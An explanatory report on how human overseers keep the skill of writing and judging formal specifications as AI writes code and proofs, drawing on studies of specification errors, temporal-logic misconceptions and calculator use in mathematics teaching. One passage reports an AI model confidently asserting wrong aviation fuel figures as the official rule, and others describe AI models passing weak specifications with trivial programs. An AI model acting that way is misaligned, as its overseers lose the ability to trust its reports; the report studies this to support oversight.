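# Keeping human specification skills when AI does most of the technical work

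## What specification skill is, and how its loss would show

A specification states what a system must and must not do, separate from how the system does it. "The lift never moves with its doors open" is a specification. It leaves the motor, the wiring and the control program to whoever builds the lift. In software, the people who wrote the specification often wrote the program too, or sat near those who did, and could settle unclear points as they came up. AI systems now write a large share of programs, and they can also write mathematical proofs that programs work. People still have to write the specification, or judge whether one that an AI has written matches what they want. An overseer is the person responsible for deciding whether to accept a specification and the AI work done to meet it. Specification skill is what an overseer needs to do that job well. It may weaken, or never develop,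 in people who can use AI for the rest of the technical work.

There is no industry-wide figure for how much code AI writes, and the available figures vary by source. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that figure along with a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

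In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave AI models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs met them (*A benchmark for vericoding*). At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and on 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use for proofs. Models have improved since, so current success rates are probably higher.

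### Verification and validation

A formal specification is written in a logic or programming language and is precise enough for a machine to check a system against it. It usually consists of preconditions, which the input must meet, and postconditions, which the output must meet.

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this by which inputs they cover. Tests cover a finite number of inputs, checks inside the running program cover the inputs it actually receives, and a proof covers every possible input.

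Validation is checking that the specification matches what people want. It has no equivalent of a proof because, as Lahiri argues, the user is the only authority on what the user wants. An engineer can check a program against its specification, but there is usually no further document to check the specification against.

### A sorting program that sorts nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and their only written requirement is that the output is in order. Formally, no number in the output is greater than any number after it.

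A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification for every input, but it is useless. An empty list contains no pairs of numbers, so none can break the rule. Logicians call a rule that holds for this reason vacuously true.

The missing clause is that every number must appear in the output exactly as many times as it does in the input. Mathematicians call such an output a permutation of the input. The counts matter because a list can contain the same number more than once.

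| Output for the input [3, 1, 3] | In order | Same items, ignoring how often | Same items, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

A program that drops repeats would satisfy the looser wording, and one that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the counting clause alone. A textbook example in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) combines the order and counting clauses, as "sorted" and "permutation". For plain numbers, the two together allow exactly one output. But if the items are invoices sorted by date, two from the same day can come out in either order, and only the person who wants them sorted can decide whether that matters.

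A proof of correctness does not expose the gap, because it establishes only that the specification accepts the program's output for every input. The proof checker uses only the program, the specification and the proof, and none of these records what the person had in mind. With the order clause alone, the specification accepts every output the person would accept, along with many others. The theorem about the empty-list program is therefore true and its proof is valid, so a correct checker should accept it. A second checker or a more careful proof would not help, because both would start from the same specification. Tests that an AI derives from that specification would not help either. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, warn that one wrong reading of a requirement can spread in this way through code, tests and documentation at once.

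A specification that demands too much is usually easier to notice than one that demands too little. If it requires each number to be strictly smaller than the next, and also requires the items to stay the same, no program can satisfy it for [3, 1, 3]. The proof fails, and somebody looks for the reason. The exception is a specification whose assumptions contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker accepts any program.

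Students have run into both problems with sorting. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes groups of students who had to specify, write and verify two sorting routines. Three groups wrote specifications that contradicted themselves, so their proofs meant nothing. Only two of the three could fix their specifications. Every other group proved that the output was a sorted list. The hardest part was proving that it was a permutation of the input, which gives anyone short of time a reason to specify only that the output is sorted.

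Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both arrays and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected specification also requires the result to include every item that appears in both arrays. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the tasks that AI models had solved. They judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations from a different language. Where a Dafny specification in the sample was weak, the models wrote a trivial program and the checker accepted it.

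### Five abilities

In *Skills for the future software profession*, Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) summarise two round tables of researchers and engineers. They conclude that judging whether specifications capture intent will be "the defining human skill" as AI takes over writing them. This is expert opinion unsupported by measurement, and whether people will continue to need the skill is a separate dispute. "Judging" covers several abilities, and a person can have one without another, so it helps to split the skill into parts that an examiner could test one at a time.

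Specification begins with eliciting, or finding out what people want. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One customer expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single 2 left in. Another expects [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone. To test this skill, an examiner could play a customer with a fixed list of wishes, mention some of them only when asked, and count how many the examinee uncovers. Software can do part of the eliciting. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to build, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user whether a given output is right. The user doesn't have to think of these questions but still has to know what the program should do.

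Writing a specification means stating precisely what someone has already decided they want. To test this skill alone, the examiner tells the candidate everything that is wanted, so that a failure to ask good questions doesn't affect the result. Lahiri gives two measures of a specification. It is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is perfectly sound but far from complete, because it also accepts an ordered list with items missing. One way to score both is to collect inputs with their correct outputs and check that the specification accepts them, then alter the outputs and count how many of the altered ones it rejects.

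Reading a specification means working out what it permits. For example, a test could ask whether the empty list is an acceptable output for [3, 1, 3], given only the order clause. The answer follows logically from the clause, regardless of what anyone wanted, so an examiner can mark it mechanically.

Finding a behaviour that a specification wrongly allows or forbids is harder than reading the specification, because the reader may have to notice a clause that is missing. The reviewers who passed the common-elements specification may well have understood every symbol in it. A test would give the candidate a plain description of the goal and a specification with a seeded fault, an error planted so that the examiner can score whether the candidate finds it. The test should ask for a concrete case, such as "input [3, 1, 3], output the empty list", because a candidate who only has a feeling that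 something is wrong cannot produce one.

The last step is deciding whether to accept the specification, reject it or send it back. Researchers have measured how accurately people do this for short formal specifications. A fair test mixes sound specifications with faulty ones and counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, since a person who rejects everything catches every fault. In real work, the decision also involves weighing tests, code and specification against each other when they disagree, and Roychoudhury and colleagues expect this weighing to become the core of the job.

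The five abilities above do not include proving. Most of the student groups with the sorting routines could fully specify them, but many struggled to verify what they had specified, partly because success depended on hidden details of the tool. An overseer who leaves proofs to an AI may lose skill at proving without losing any of the five abilities. The definitions do not show whether practice at proving helps maintain those abilities.

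### Three kinds of harm

Three things can go wrong when a tool takes over skilled work, and detecting each requires a different comparison. Two of them concern unaided performance, or how well a person does a task without the AI or other tool.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a tool takes over the task. To detect it, researchers have to test the same people unaided before they start using the tool and again after a period of using it. They also need a comparison group that kept working without the tool, because people change over the years for other reasons. The second test must use new material, because anyone who has seen the empty-list trick once will spot it the next time, even if they would miss a different gap.

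Failure to acquire means a person never gains a skill because a tool did the work they would have learned it from. A before-and-after test misses this harm and can even show a gain, because a beginner who learns a little while using the tool still scores higher at the end. To detect the harm, researchers need to compare people who learned with the tool to people who learned without it, ideally assigned at random, and test everyone without the tool.

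Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It can affect people whose unaided skill is intact, so testing them without the tool will not detect it. Researchers have to compare the decisions people make when the advice is right with those they make when it is wrong. A third set of cases, without advice, shows whether people could have found the fault alone.

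AI advice that is good on average can hide bad advice, as a small experiment shows. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one error in each of five short functions that depended on specialist rules, then asked AI models to review the code without giving them a specification. One function computed the reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, with the figures for jets and piston aircraft swapped. In all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, asserted that the swapped figures were the official rule. It also missed an error in a rule about medical diagnosis codes every time, and caught the other three errors every time. An overseer who repeated its verdicts would have been right about three of the five functions. Approving the fuel code would be automation bias if the overseer knew the rule. An overseer who didn't know it would lack the knowledge needed to catch the error,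 and a warning about trusting machines would do little to help.

In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025) had undergraduates write specifications in the B-method, a formal notation. ChatGPT did not make the specifications more correct, and students who trusted it less tended to do better work. This looks like automation bias among the more trusting students, but stronger students may have had less reason to trust a tool that was not helping. Only comparing how students respond to right and wrong advice could separate the two explanations.

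Developers can gradually stop understanding the purpose and design of a particular system that AI agents maintain, which Roychoudhury and colleagues call cognitive debt. This loss is easy to confuse with deskilling, but an overseer who has it might do very well on unfamiliar exercises and still approve a bad specification at work because they don't know what the system is for.

### Why grades earned with the tool mislead

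When people work with an AI tool, their results reflect both their own skill and the tool's contribution. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) gave 14 master's students at the University of Porto two Dafny exercises, one with ChatGPT and one without, and allowed up to half an hour for each. The average grade was 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. On the parts where students had to write both the specification and the program, the average was 15.26 with ChatGPT and 8.82 without it.

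All 14 students passed with ChatGPT, but just five passed without it. A teacher who saw only the assisted grades would have had no way to identify the nine who could not pass alone.

The low unaided grades do not show that AI had harmed anyone, either. Twelve of the 14 students already used AI at least sometimes for Dafny exercises, but the study had no earlier unaided test of them and no group that had learned without AI. The exercises may just have been hard for people new to Dafny.

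Detecting a loss of specification skill would take a study that follows people for years and tests them with the AI off. Searches up to late 2026 found no long-term study of specification skill under AI use. Existing long studies of programmers measure other things. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote substantially more code and also deleted significantly more. The logs record everyday work, including work done with AI, rather than tests with the AI off. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers for six months and asked how they experienced their work; 95 of them answered both questionnaires.

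The evidence therefore has to come from other skills that machines took over earlier, in mathematics teaching, medicine, accounting, aviation and ordinary programming. The comparison is imperfect because whether a specification is missing a clause depends on what somebody wanted, while a growth in the colon is either present or absent regardless of what the doctor wants.

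## Experiments on people reading and judging formal specifications

Several research groups have given short formal specifications to volunteers, students, programmers and researchers and scored their interpretations. The results help show how much specification skill people already have, which is useful to know before asking how AI might affect it.

Most of these experiments used temporal logic, a notation for rules about how a system behaves over time. Engineers use it to check hardware and software designs, and roboticists increasingly use it to plan what robots do.

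### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic treats time as a sequence of states. A trace records what is true in each state. Here is one for a panel with a red light and a blue light:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and all later states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | on | on | on | off |
| Blue | off | off | on | on |

"Always Red" requires Red to be on in every state, so this trace violates it because Red is off in state 4. "Eventually Blue" requires Blue to be on in at least one state, and the trace satisfies it because Blue is on in state 3. "Red until Blue" requires Blue to come on at some point and Red to be on in every state before that. The trace satisfies this formula too, because Blue first comes on in state 3 and Red is on in states 1 and 2. Red is also on in state 3, which the formula allows but doesn't require.

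Another operator, "Next", refers to the following state. "Next Blue" is false here because Blue is off in state 2. A formula with no operator, such as "Red", applies only to the first state.

When operators nest, their order matters. "Eventually always Blue" means that from some point on, Blue stays on, which is true of this trace. "Always eventually Red" means that in every state, Red is either on or will be on later. This is false here because Red is never on after state 3.

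Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to measured quantities and gives each operator a time window. A rule for a robot might read "always, from step 0 to step 30, the distance to the nearest opponent is more than 1". A robot that never moves could satisfy that rule. "Eventually, from step 0 to step 30, the distance to the goal is 0" requires the robot to reach the goal but allows it to run into an opponent on the way.

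### Reading and writing temporal logic

Two researchers from Brown University attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This led to a two-year study, which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Little Tricky Logic*.

In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for one another, and software steered the class towards questions that drew conflicting answers. This revealed confusions that an expert might not have thought to test. The team made a fixed test from the most revealing questions and gave it to 57 students the following year. They then gave a sample of it to 29 researchers who had seen the logic before, most of whom worked in formal methods (the use of logic to specify and check systems). Finally, 11 more students reasoned aloud while answering similar questions.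 The three tasks were deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula, putting a formula into English, and writing a formula for an English sentence. Two team members developed a catalogue of errors and tested it by separately classifying the same 28 formulas, and their classifications agreed very closely.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the catalogue with more than 3,000 answers from students and from people at a specialist symposium. These are the main errors from the two studies, each with a formula:

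| Error | Formula | What people took it to mean | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak "until" | Red until Blue | Red can stay on forever and Blue need never come on | Blue must come on |
| Exclusive "until" | Red until Blue | Red must go off when Blue comes on | Red may stay on |
| Missing "always" | if Red then eventually Blue | Whenever Red is on, Blue is on then or later | The rule applies only to the first state |
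| Missing "eventually" | Red | Red comes on at some point | Red is on in the first state |
| Wrong moment | Red and Blue | Red is on, and then Blue is on | Both are on in the first state |
| Unconstrained start | eventually (Red and next always not Red) | Red is on in exactly one state | Red is on at least once and later goes off for good |
| Spreading "next" | next next next Red | Red is on for the next three states | Red is on in the fourth state |

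Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake when people wrote formulas, and it appeared in at least one answer to every writing question in the first study. The weak "until" error was rare in writing but appeared when people matched traces to formulas or translated formulas into English. About half of the 57 students made it, as did 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud. Only beginners made the spreading "next" error.

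The unconstrained start is another form of the empty-list problem. Every trace with Red on in exactly one state satisfies the formula, but so does a trace in which Red flashes twenty times before going off for good. The writer has to exclude the earlier flashes by adding that Red is off until the one state in which it is on. In the follow-up study, 14 people left this out, including some at the symposium.

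Writing produced more errors than reading in every group:

| Group | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|
| First study: 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| First study: 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| First study: 11 students reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Follow-up: 22 students taught the logic, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| Follow-up: 18 students taught the logic, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| Follow-up: 24 people from the symposium and their research groups | 20% | 34% |
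| Follow-up: 31 students working from a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| Follow-up: 24 students from that course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The marking may explain some of this gap. A student who turns "Red until Blue" into "Red is on until Blue is on" gets the reading question right without showing what they think "until" means, whereas a formula they write has an exact meaning. The reading and writing questions were also about different rules, and the groups took different versions of the test, so only large differences between rows mean much. Even so, a third of the formulas that the symposium group wrote were wrong, although they described only a panel with three lights. However, the group had little time, and many of their questions concerned a less familiar version of the logic in which traces are finite.

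Matching a single trace to a formula was much easier. In the follow-up, the taught students got 2% to 3% of those questions wrong, and the symposium group 8%. The Brown researchers have since built an online practice site, the LTL Tutor, around the errors in the catalogue.

### Judging whether the rules are enough

An overseer has to decide whether every behaviour that a specification allows is acceptable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, and had to say whether blue would win under every plan that obeyed the rules. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan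 could obey it, or that it was invalid because blue could obey it and still lose.

The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from formal methods research groups invited by email. All worked through an explanation of the game and the notation, with practice questions and feedback, and then judged 30 cases each. They earned 67 cents for every correct answer, and the best score earned a $25 bonus. The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation across participants of 20 percentage points.

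Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33% on average. But half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time could expect about 50%, slightly more than the average participant scored.

Participants showed affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. Most of their answers were right when the specification was valid and wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations respectively. The evidence for a bias is the contrast between the two cases. Errors on the faulty specifications alone would prove little, because someone guessing among three answers would usually be wrong on any specification.

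Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A winning plan shows only that the rules allow success. To validate a specification, a person has to show that the rules allow no losing plan, which takes much longer.

The participants had received no automated judgement that the rules were sound, so this tendency isn't automation bias. An overseer who reads an AI's specification along with the AI's assurance that it is correct could be subject to both. If most specifications that reach an overseer at work are sound, a habit of approving them would look like good judgement until a faulty one arrived.

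Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279, so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's ranking. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, but their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so it could not be used to identify which specifications needed a second look. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

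The format of the specifications made no significant difference to accuracy either. Participants saw some as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and many preferred the English. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with longer and more deeply nested rules, but not significantly. Researchers had often assumed that people find such rules easy to interpret. Siu and colleagues checked 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

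### Asking people to draw examples

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them work through more of the possibilities might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. The game was simpler. A blue piece had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of any of the stationary red pieces. Each participant judged ten specifications and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

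A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other participants had to draw routes on the screen first. To answer "valid", they had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won, and to answer "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For some of these participants, software checked each route and rejected it if it broke the specification.

Accuracy was 65% overall, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, people who drew routes without checking scored 66%, and people whose routes the software checked scored 67%. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.453). Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to 36 without checking and 40 with checking.

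The results do not rule out a small benefit. Each group had about 15 people after the researchers excluded eight who had given up, and scores varied so much from person to person that the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points. The experiment also lasted a single session, and Hurley and colleagues note that teaching methods of this kind have shown their strongest effects over a semester or more.

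The routes suggest why drawing them helped so little. Without checking, 34% of them broke the specification they were supposed to obey, so they didn't show what it allowed. A specification is invalid if even one route that obeys it loses, so drawing three winning routes doesn't prove it valid, because a fourth could still lose. When the specification was faulty, the participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to produce examples, but didn't produce the losing ones that would have exposed the fault. One participant took a more promising approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the rules could stop it.

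Affirmation bias did not show up clearly here, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. However, when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace questions from the first Brown study, they found a pattern similar to their own, with people having more trouble recognising that a trace broke a formula than that it satisfied one. The bias seems real, but its size depends on the task.

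### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

The two game experiments look alike, and it is tempting to read the later score as progress. But the first had three possible answers and the second had two, so random guessing gives 33% in one and 50% in the other. A standard correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options. If *n* is the number of options and *k* is the share of cases in which people know the answer, then

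accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

This gives a *k* of about 18% for the first experiment and 30% for the second. The correction is rough, since participants in the first experiment clearly did not guess evenly. The second experiment also used different games and longer specifications, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49, and its 65% leaves out the people who gave up.

Scores this low make deskilling hard to measure. The control group scored 62% on a test where guessing gives 50%, so losing all their skill would have lowered their average by only 12 points. A study that follows overseers for years would need cases that its participants can mostly solve at the start, or a real loss of skill could go unnoticed.

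### A review of 300 specifications in Lean

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare look at careful review of specifications by a specialist, rather than by volunteers with a few minutes per case. The researchers had AI models turn 3,037 programming exercises into specifications in Lean, each with two versions of its postcondition. One version defines a correct answer in logical terms. The other is a small program that accepts or rejects a given answer, so the researchers can run it on test cases. AI agents then proved, for every exercise, that the two versions agree on all valid inputs.

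Such a proof can expose a slip in one version but not a misreading that both versions share. One author with Lean experience therefore compared 300 of the exercises with their English descriptions, without AI help. To record an error, the reviewer had to supply a test case that exposed it, a written analysis and a corrected file.

All 300 had already passed test cases and checks by AI judges, but 22 (7%) contained errors. The review found 21, and an attempt to prove a program correct revealed the other. Some of the errors were in the programs, not the specifications.

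Across all the checks, the researchers counted 14 errors in the specifications themselves. Human review alone found nine. In all nine cases, the AI agents had already proved the theorem about the two versions, but they had used a wrong statement of the problem. Three more errors turned up in both the review and the proof attempts. The remaining two turned up only in the proof attempts, after the reviewer had missed them.

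One error the reviewer missed came from missing brackets. The specification was meant to require, for every position *i* below *n*, that A is true exactly when B is. It was written as "for all *i*, *i* < *n* → A ↔ B". Lean groups this as "(*i* < *n* → A) ↔ B", so the specification rejects every possible output. A person who knows the intended meaning will tend to read the line that way.

This review shows that a skilled person can find faults that tests, AI judges and a valid proof have all missed, but not how many such faults the person overlooks. The only reviewer was also an author and knew the format well, and nobody planted errors to measure the reviewer's detection rate. As a rough check, the reviewer caught three of the five specification errors that proof attempts exposed, but five is too few to estimate a rate.

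In a second review, two people examined 100 specifications that the researchers' own trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted. They found ten faulty ones. Every fault was a missing limit on the inputs, such as a range of values stated in the exercise. Both reviewers looked at 20 of the 100 and agreed on all 20. They had to give a concrete failing input for each error, which probably helped them agree because it left less room for opinion.

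People can make mistakes even when they label specifications carefully. In one evaluation that Lahiri describes, automatic measures found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which the human labellers had missed.

### Would working engineers do better?

Grid games are simple, and both groups who used them say their results do not translate directly to real systems. An engineer at work has more than 67 cents at stake, knows what the system is for, and can run tools and ask colleagues. These advantages could matter a great deal. But the games had goals that fit in a sentence, while the people who commission real systems often struggle to say what they want.

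Gaps turn up in real specifications as well as in games. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that part of the specification for IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. In six verified Dafny systems, a tool called IronSpec found ten specification faults, each of which would have let an incorrect program pass verification. These cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the builders had already caught.

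The volunteers also had little training. Teaching seems to help with reading and writing specifications. In the Brown follow-up, students who learned the logic in a dedicated course made far fewer errors than those who worked from a textbook, although they were different students taking different tests. Siu and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. These experts often used everyday reasoning where the logic required something stricter, and their years of experience predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did.

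There is little evidence on how well experts judge whole specifications. Only 13 people in the 2023 experiment counted as familiar with formal methods. In the 2024 experiment, only seven rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5, and familiarity had no significant effect. Siu and colleagues say that formal methods researchers rarely check specifications by hand, so they may have had little practice at this task. Neither experiment included a group trained to look for loopholes. Hurley and colleagues propose testing people who do that for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

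Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about unfamiliar notation more directly in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, short Python functions with AI-written postconditions, also in Python. The participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what random guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither years of experience nor practice at writing such conditions predicted accuracy.

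English explanations did not help overall, even when they were exact. When an explanation left out part of the condition, people were less accurate than with an exact one and more confident than with no explanation.

One function in the experiment returned a sorted list of the items that two lists share, without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition was wrong when the first list contained a repeated item. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1], but the postcondition required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error, while 92% recognised the correct postcondition.

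Even the "correct" postcondition would always accept an empty list, like GPT-4's common-elements specification. Kaufman and colleagues counted a postcondition as correct if it never rejected a right answer, so their 49% measures only how well people notice wrong requirements. To assess missing requirements, they asked participants to rate how completely each postcondition described the function. Those ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the postcondition could catch.

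These programmers may have trusted the postconditions because an AI wrote them, or they may have found it harder to refute a condition than to confirm one. Kaufman and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their experiment couldn't distinguish them because it included no human-written postconditions. The timings fit the second explanation, since people spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

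Notation matters for some tasks. In an experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found that people wrote compliance rules more accurately with ready-made patterns than in linear temporal logic. With patterns, the writer doesn't have to combine operators by hand, the step where many of the errors in the Brown catalogue arise. This result doesn't show whether patterns also help a reader notice a missing rule.

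There is still little evidence about how well ordinary engineers understand specifications in Lean, the language of the 300 reviewed specifications. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned test of how well software engineers understand Lean specifications, including one with a deliberately wrong clause. The researchers had not run the test when they published the plan.

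## Calculators and computer algebra in mathematics teaching

Teachers have argued about calculators since the 1970s and about software that does algebra since the 1980s. The worry is that students who leave calculation to a machine will never learn to do it, or won't understand what the machine is doing. Most students start using the tool before they have the skill, so the main harm to look for is failure to learn the skill. Researchers in mathematics education have made dozens of comparisons that could detect this harm.

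### What a computer algebra system takes over

A computer algebra system (CAS) is software that solves equations, differentiates and simplifies expressions symbolically. An ordinary calculator turns √80 into a decimal, while a CAS can also rewrite it exactly as 4√5.

A 2006 exam in the Australian state of Victoria asked students for the values of *k* that satisfy |2*k* + 1| = *k* + 1. The vertical bars mean the size of a number regardless of its sign, so |−3| is 3. A student working by hand considers two cases:

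1. If 2*k* + 1 is zero or more, the bars change nothing. The equation becomes 2*k* + 1 = *k* + 1, so *k* = 0. This value fits the case, because 2 × 0 + 1 is positive.
2. If 2*k* + 1 is negative, the bars reverse its sign. The equation becomes −2*k* − 1 = *k* + 1, so *k* = −2/3. This value fits too, because 2*k* + 1 is then −1/3.

With a computer algebra system (CAS), the student types "solve(abs(2k + 1) = k + 1, k)" and gets both solutions at once. A graphics calculator that can't do algebra finds one solution at a time. Norton, Leigh-Lancaster and colleagues (2007) point out in *Mathematical Methods and Mathematical Methods Computer Algebra System (CAS) 2006* that this could mislead a student into thinking there is only one.

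An equation is a little like a specification, in that it gives the condition *k* must satisfy but not the method for finding it. The CAS solves the equation, but the student still has to write the right one and work out what the answers mean.

Sometimes the student also has to notice a missing case. The solution of *ax* = 5 is 5/*a*, unless *a* is 0, when there is no solution. *Indispensable Manual Calculation Skills in a CAS-Environment*, by Herget, Heugl and two other mathematics educators from Germany and Austria, noted that the computer algebra systems of the time did not make this distinction.

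### Concepts first, hand practice later

If software can do the routine work, a teacher can teach the ideas first and the hand methods later. Heid (1988), in *Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus*, studied this approach with 39 college students in two classes. For the first 12 weeks they learned the concepts of calculus while graphing and algebra programs did the routine manipulation, and they practised the routine skills only in the last three weeks. A class of 100 students practised those skills for all 15 weeks. The students who learned the concepts first understood them better and did almost as well on a final exam of routine skills.

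Students may learn a procedure faster once they know what it is for, or much of the practice in an ordinary course may add little. But the exam came right after the three weeks of practice, so it did not measure how long the skills lasted. The groups were also separate classes that followed different courses, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

Garner and Garner (2001), in *Retention of Concepts and Skills in Traditional and Reformed Applied Calculus*, describe a similar experiment by Judson, also from 1988. Judson's students also calculated about as well as the comparison group, but they did not understand the concepts any better. The evidence that students can postpone hand practice is therefore more consistent than the evidence that postponing it improves their understanding.

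Garner and Garner tested 108 students at a private university in the western United States seven months after a one-semester calculus course. Of these, 51 had taken a traditional course and 57 a "reform" course, which emphasized concepts at least as much as procedures.

The test measured the two kinds of knowledge separately. One question showed the graph of a function and asked where it rose and fell. The next asked the same thing about the same function, but gave its formula and required calculus. Everyone could use a calculator.

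| Part of the test | Maximum | Reform students | Traditional students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concepts | 32 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Mainly procedures | 21 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Whole test, including mixed questions | 67 | 25.9 | 25.1 |

The two groups' total scores did not differ significantly, but their scores on concepts and on procedures did. Both groups had forgotten a lot, or had never learned it. Nearly three-quarters of the students scored half marks or less.

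Reform teaching is not the same as CAS use. The reform students used graphing calculators and some extra software, but they also had a different textbook and teacher and did much of their work in groups. Their exams consisted mostly of problems set in a practical context, while the traditional students' exams were mostly drill. Each group later did better on the kind of question most common on its own exams.

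The study had no matching test at the end of the course, so it can't show whether participants had forgotten the material or never learned it. The participants were also volunteers who had earned a C or better, and Lynn Garner, one of the two researchers, had taught the reform course.

In interviews with 16 of the students, one from the traditional course could still find a derivative (the rate at which a function changes) and the area between two curves, but could not remember what the results meant or how to use them. Six of the 16 said they could not explain what a derivative was, and five of those six had taken the traditional course.

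### Calculator studies taken together

Results from single classes can be odd, so reviewers have pooled them. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 529 measured effects from 79 reports on hand-held calculators in American schools. Calculators improved the average student's paper-and-pencil skills in every grade except Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills.

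Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the analysis in a journal in 1986. According to Barton's summary in *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students*, it found that Grade 4 children of average ability who used calculators did slightly worse at computation than those who didn't, but better at solving problems. It found no apparent effect on either skill for children of low or high ability. American schools often teach long multiplication and division around this age, so calculators may have replaced practice just when children needed it, but this is a guess.

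Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, updated the work with 53 newer studies and 307 effects. This analysis separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not:

| Test | Students | Effect of learning with calculators on calculation skills |
|---|---|---|
| With calculators | All grades and abilities | Better |
| Without calculators | Low ability in all grades, average ability in high school | Better |
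| Without calculators | Average ability up to Grade 8, high ability in all grades | No difference |

The harm in Grade 4 did not reappear, but Ellington's summary combines all grades up to Grade 8, which could hide a problem in one of them.

These results are reassuring about adding calculators to traditional instruction, which is what teachers did in the classes both analyses covered. The students presumably kept practising by hand, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens when a tool replaces that practice. Ellington also found too few data on whether students retained their skills to reach a significant result.

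Barton's own review covers tools closer to a CAS. It includes 52 studies of graphing technology and computer algebra, in courses from beginning algebra to calculus. Some studies reported several results:

| What the test measured | Better with technology | No significant difference | Worse with technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 66 | 20 | 2 |
| Procedures | 9 | 33 | 9 |

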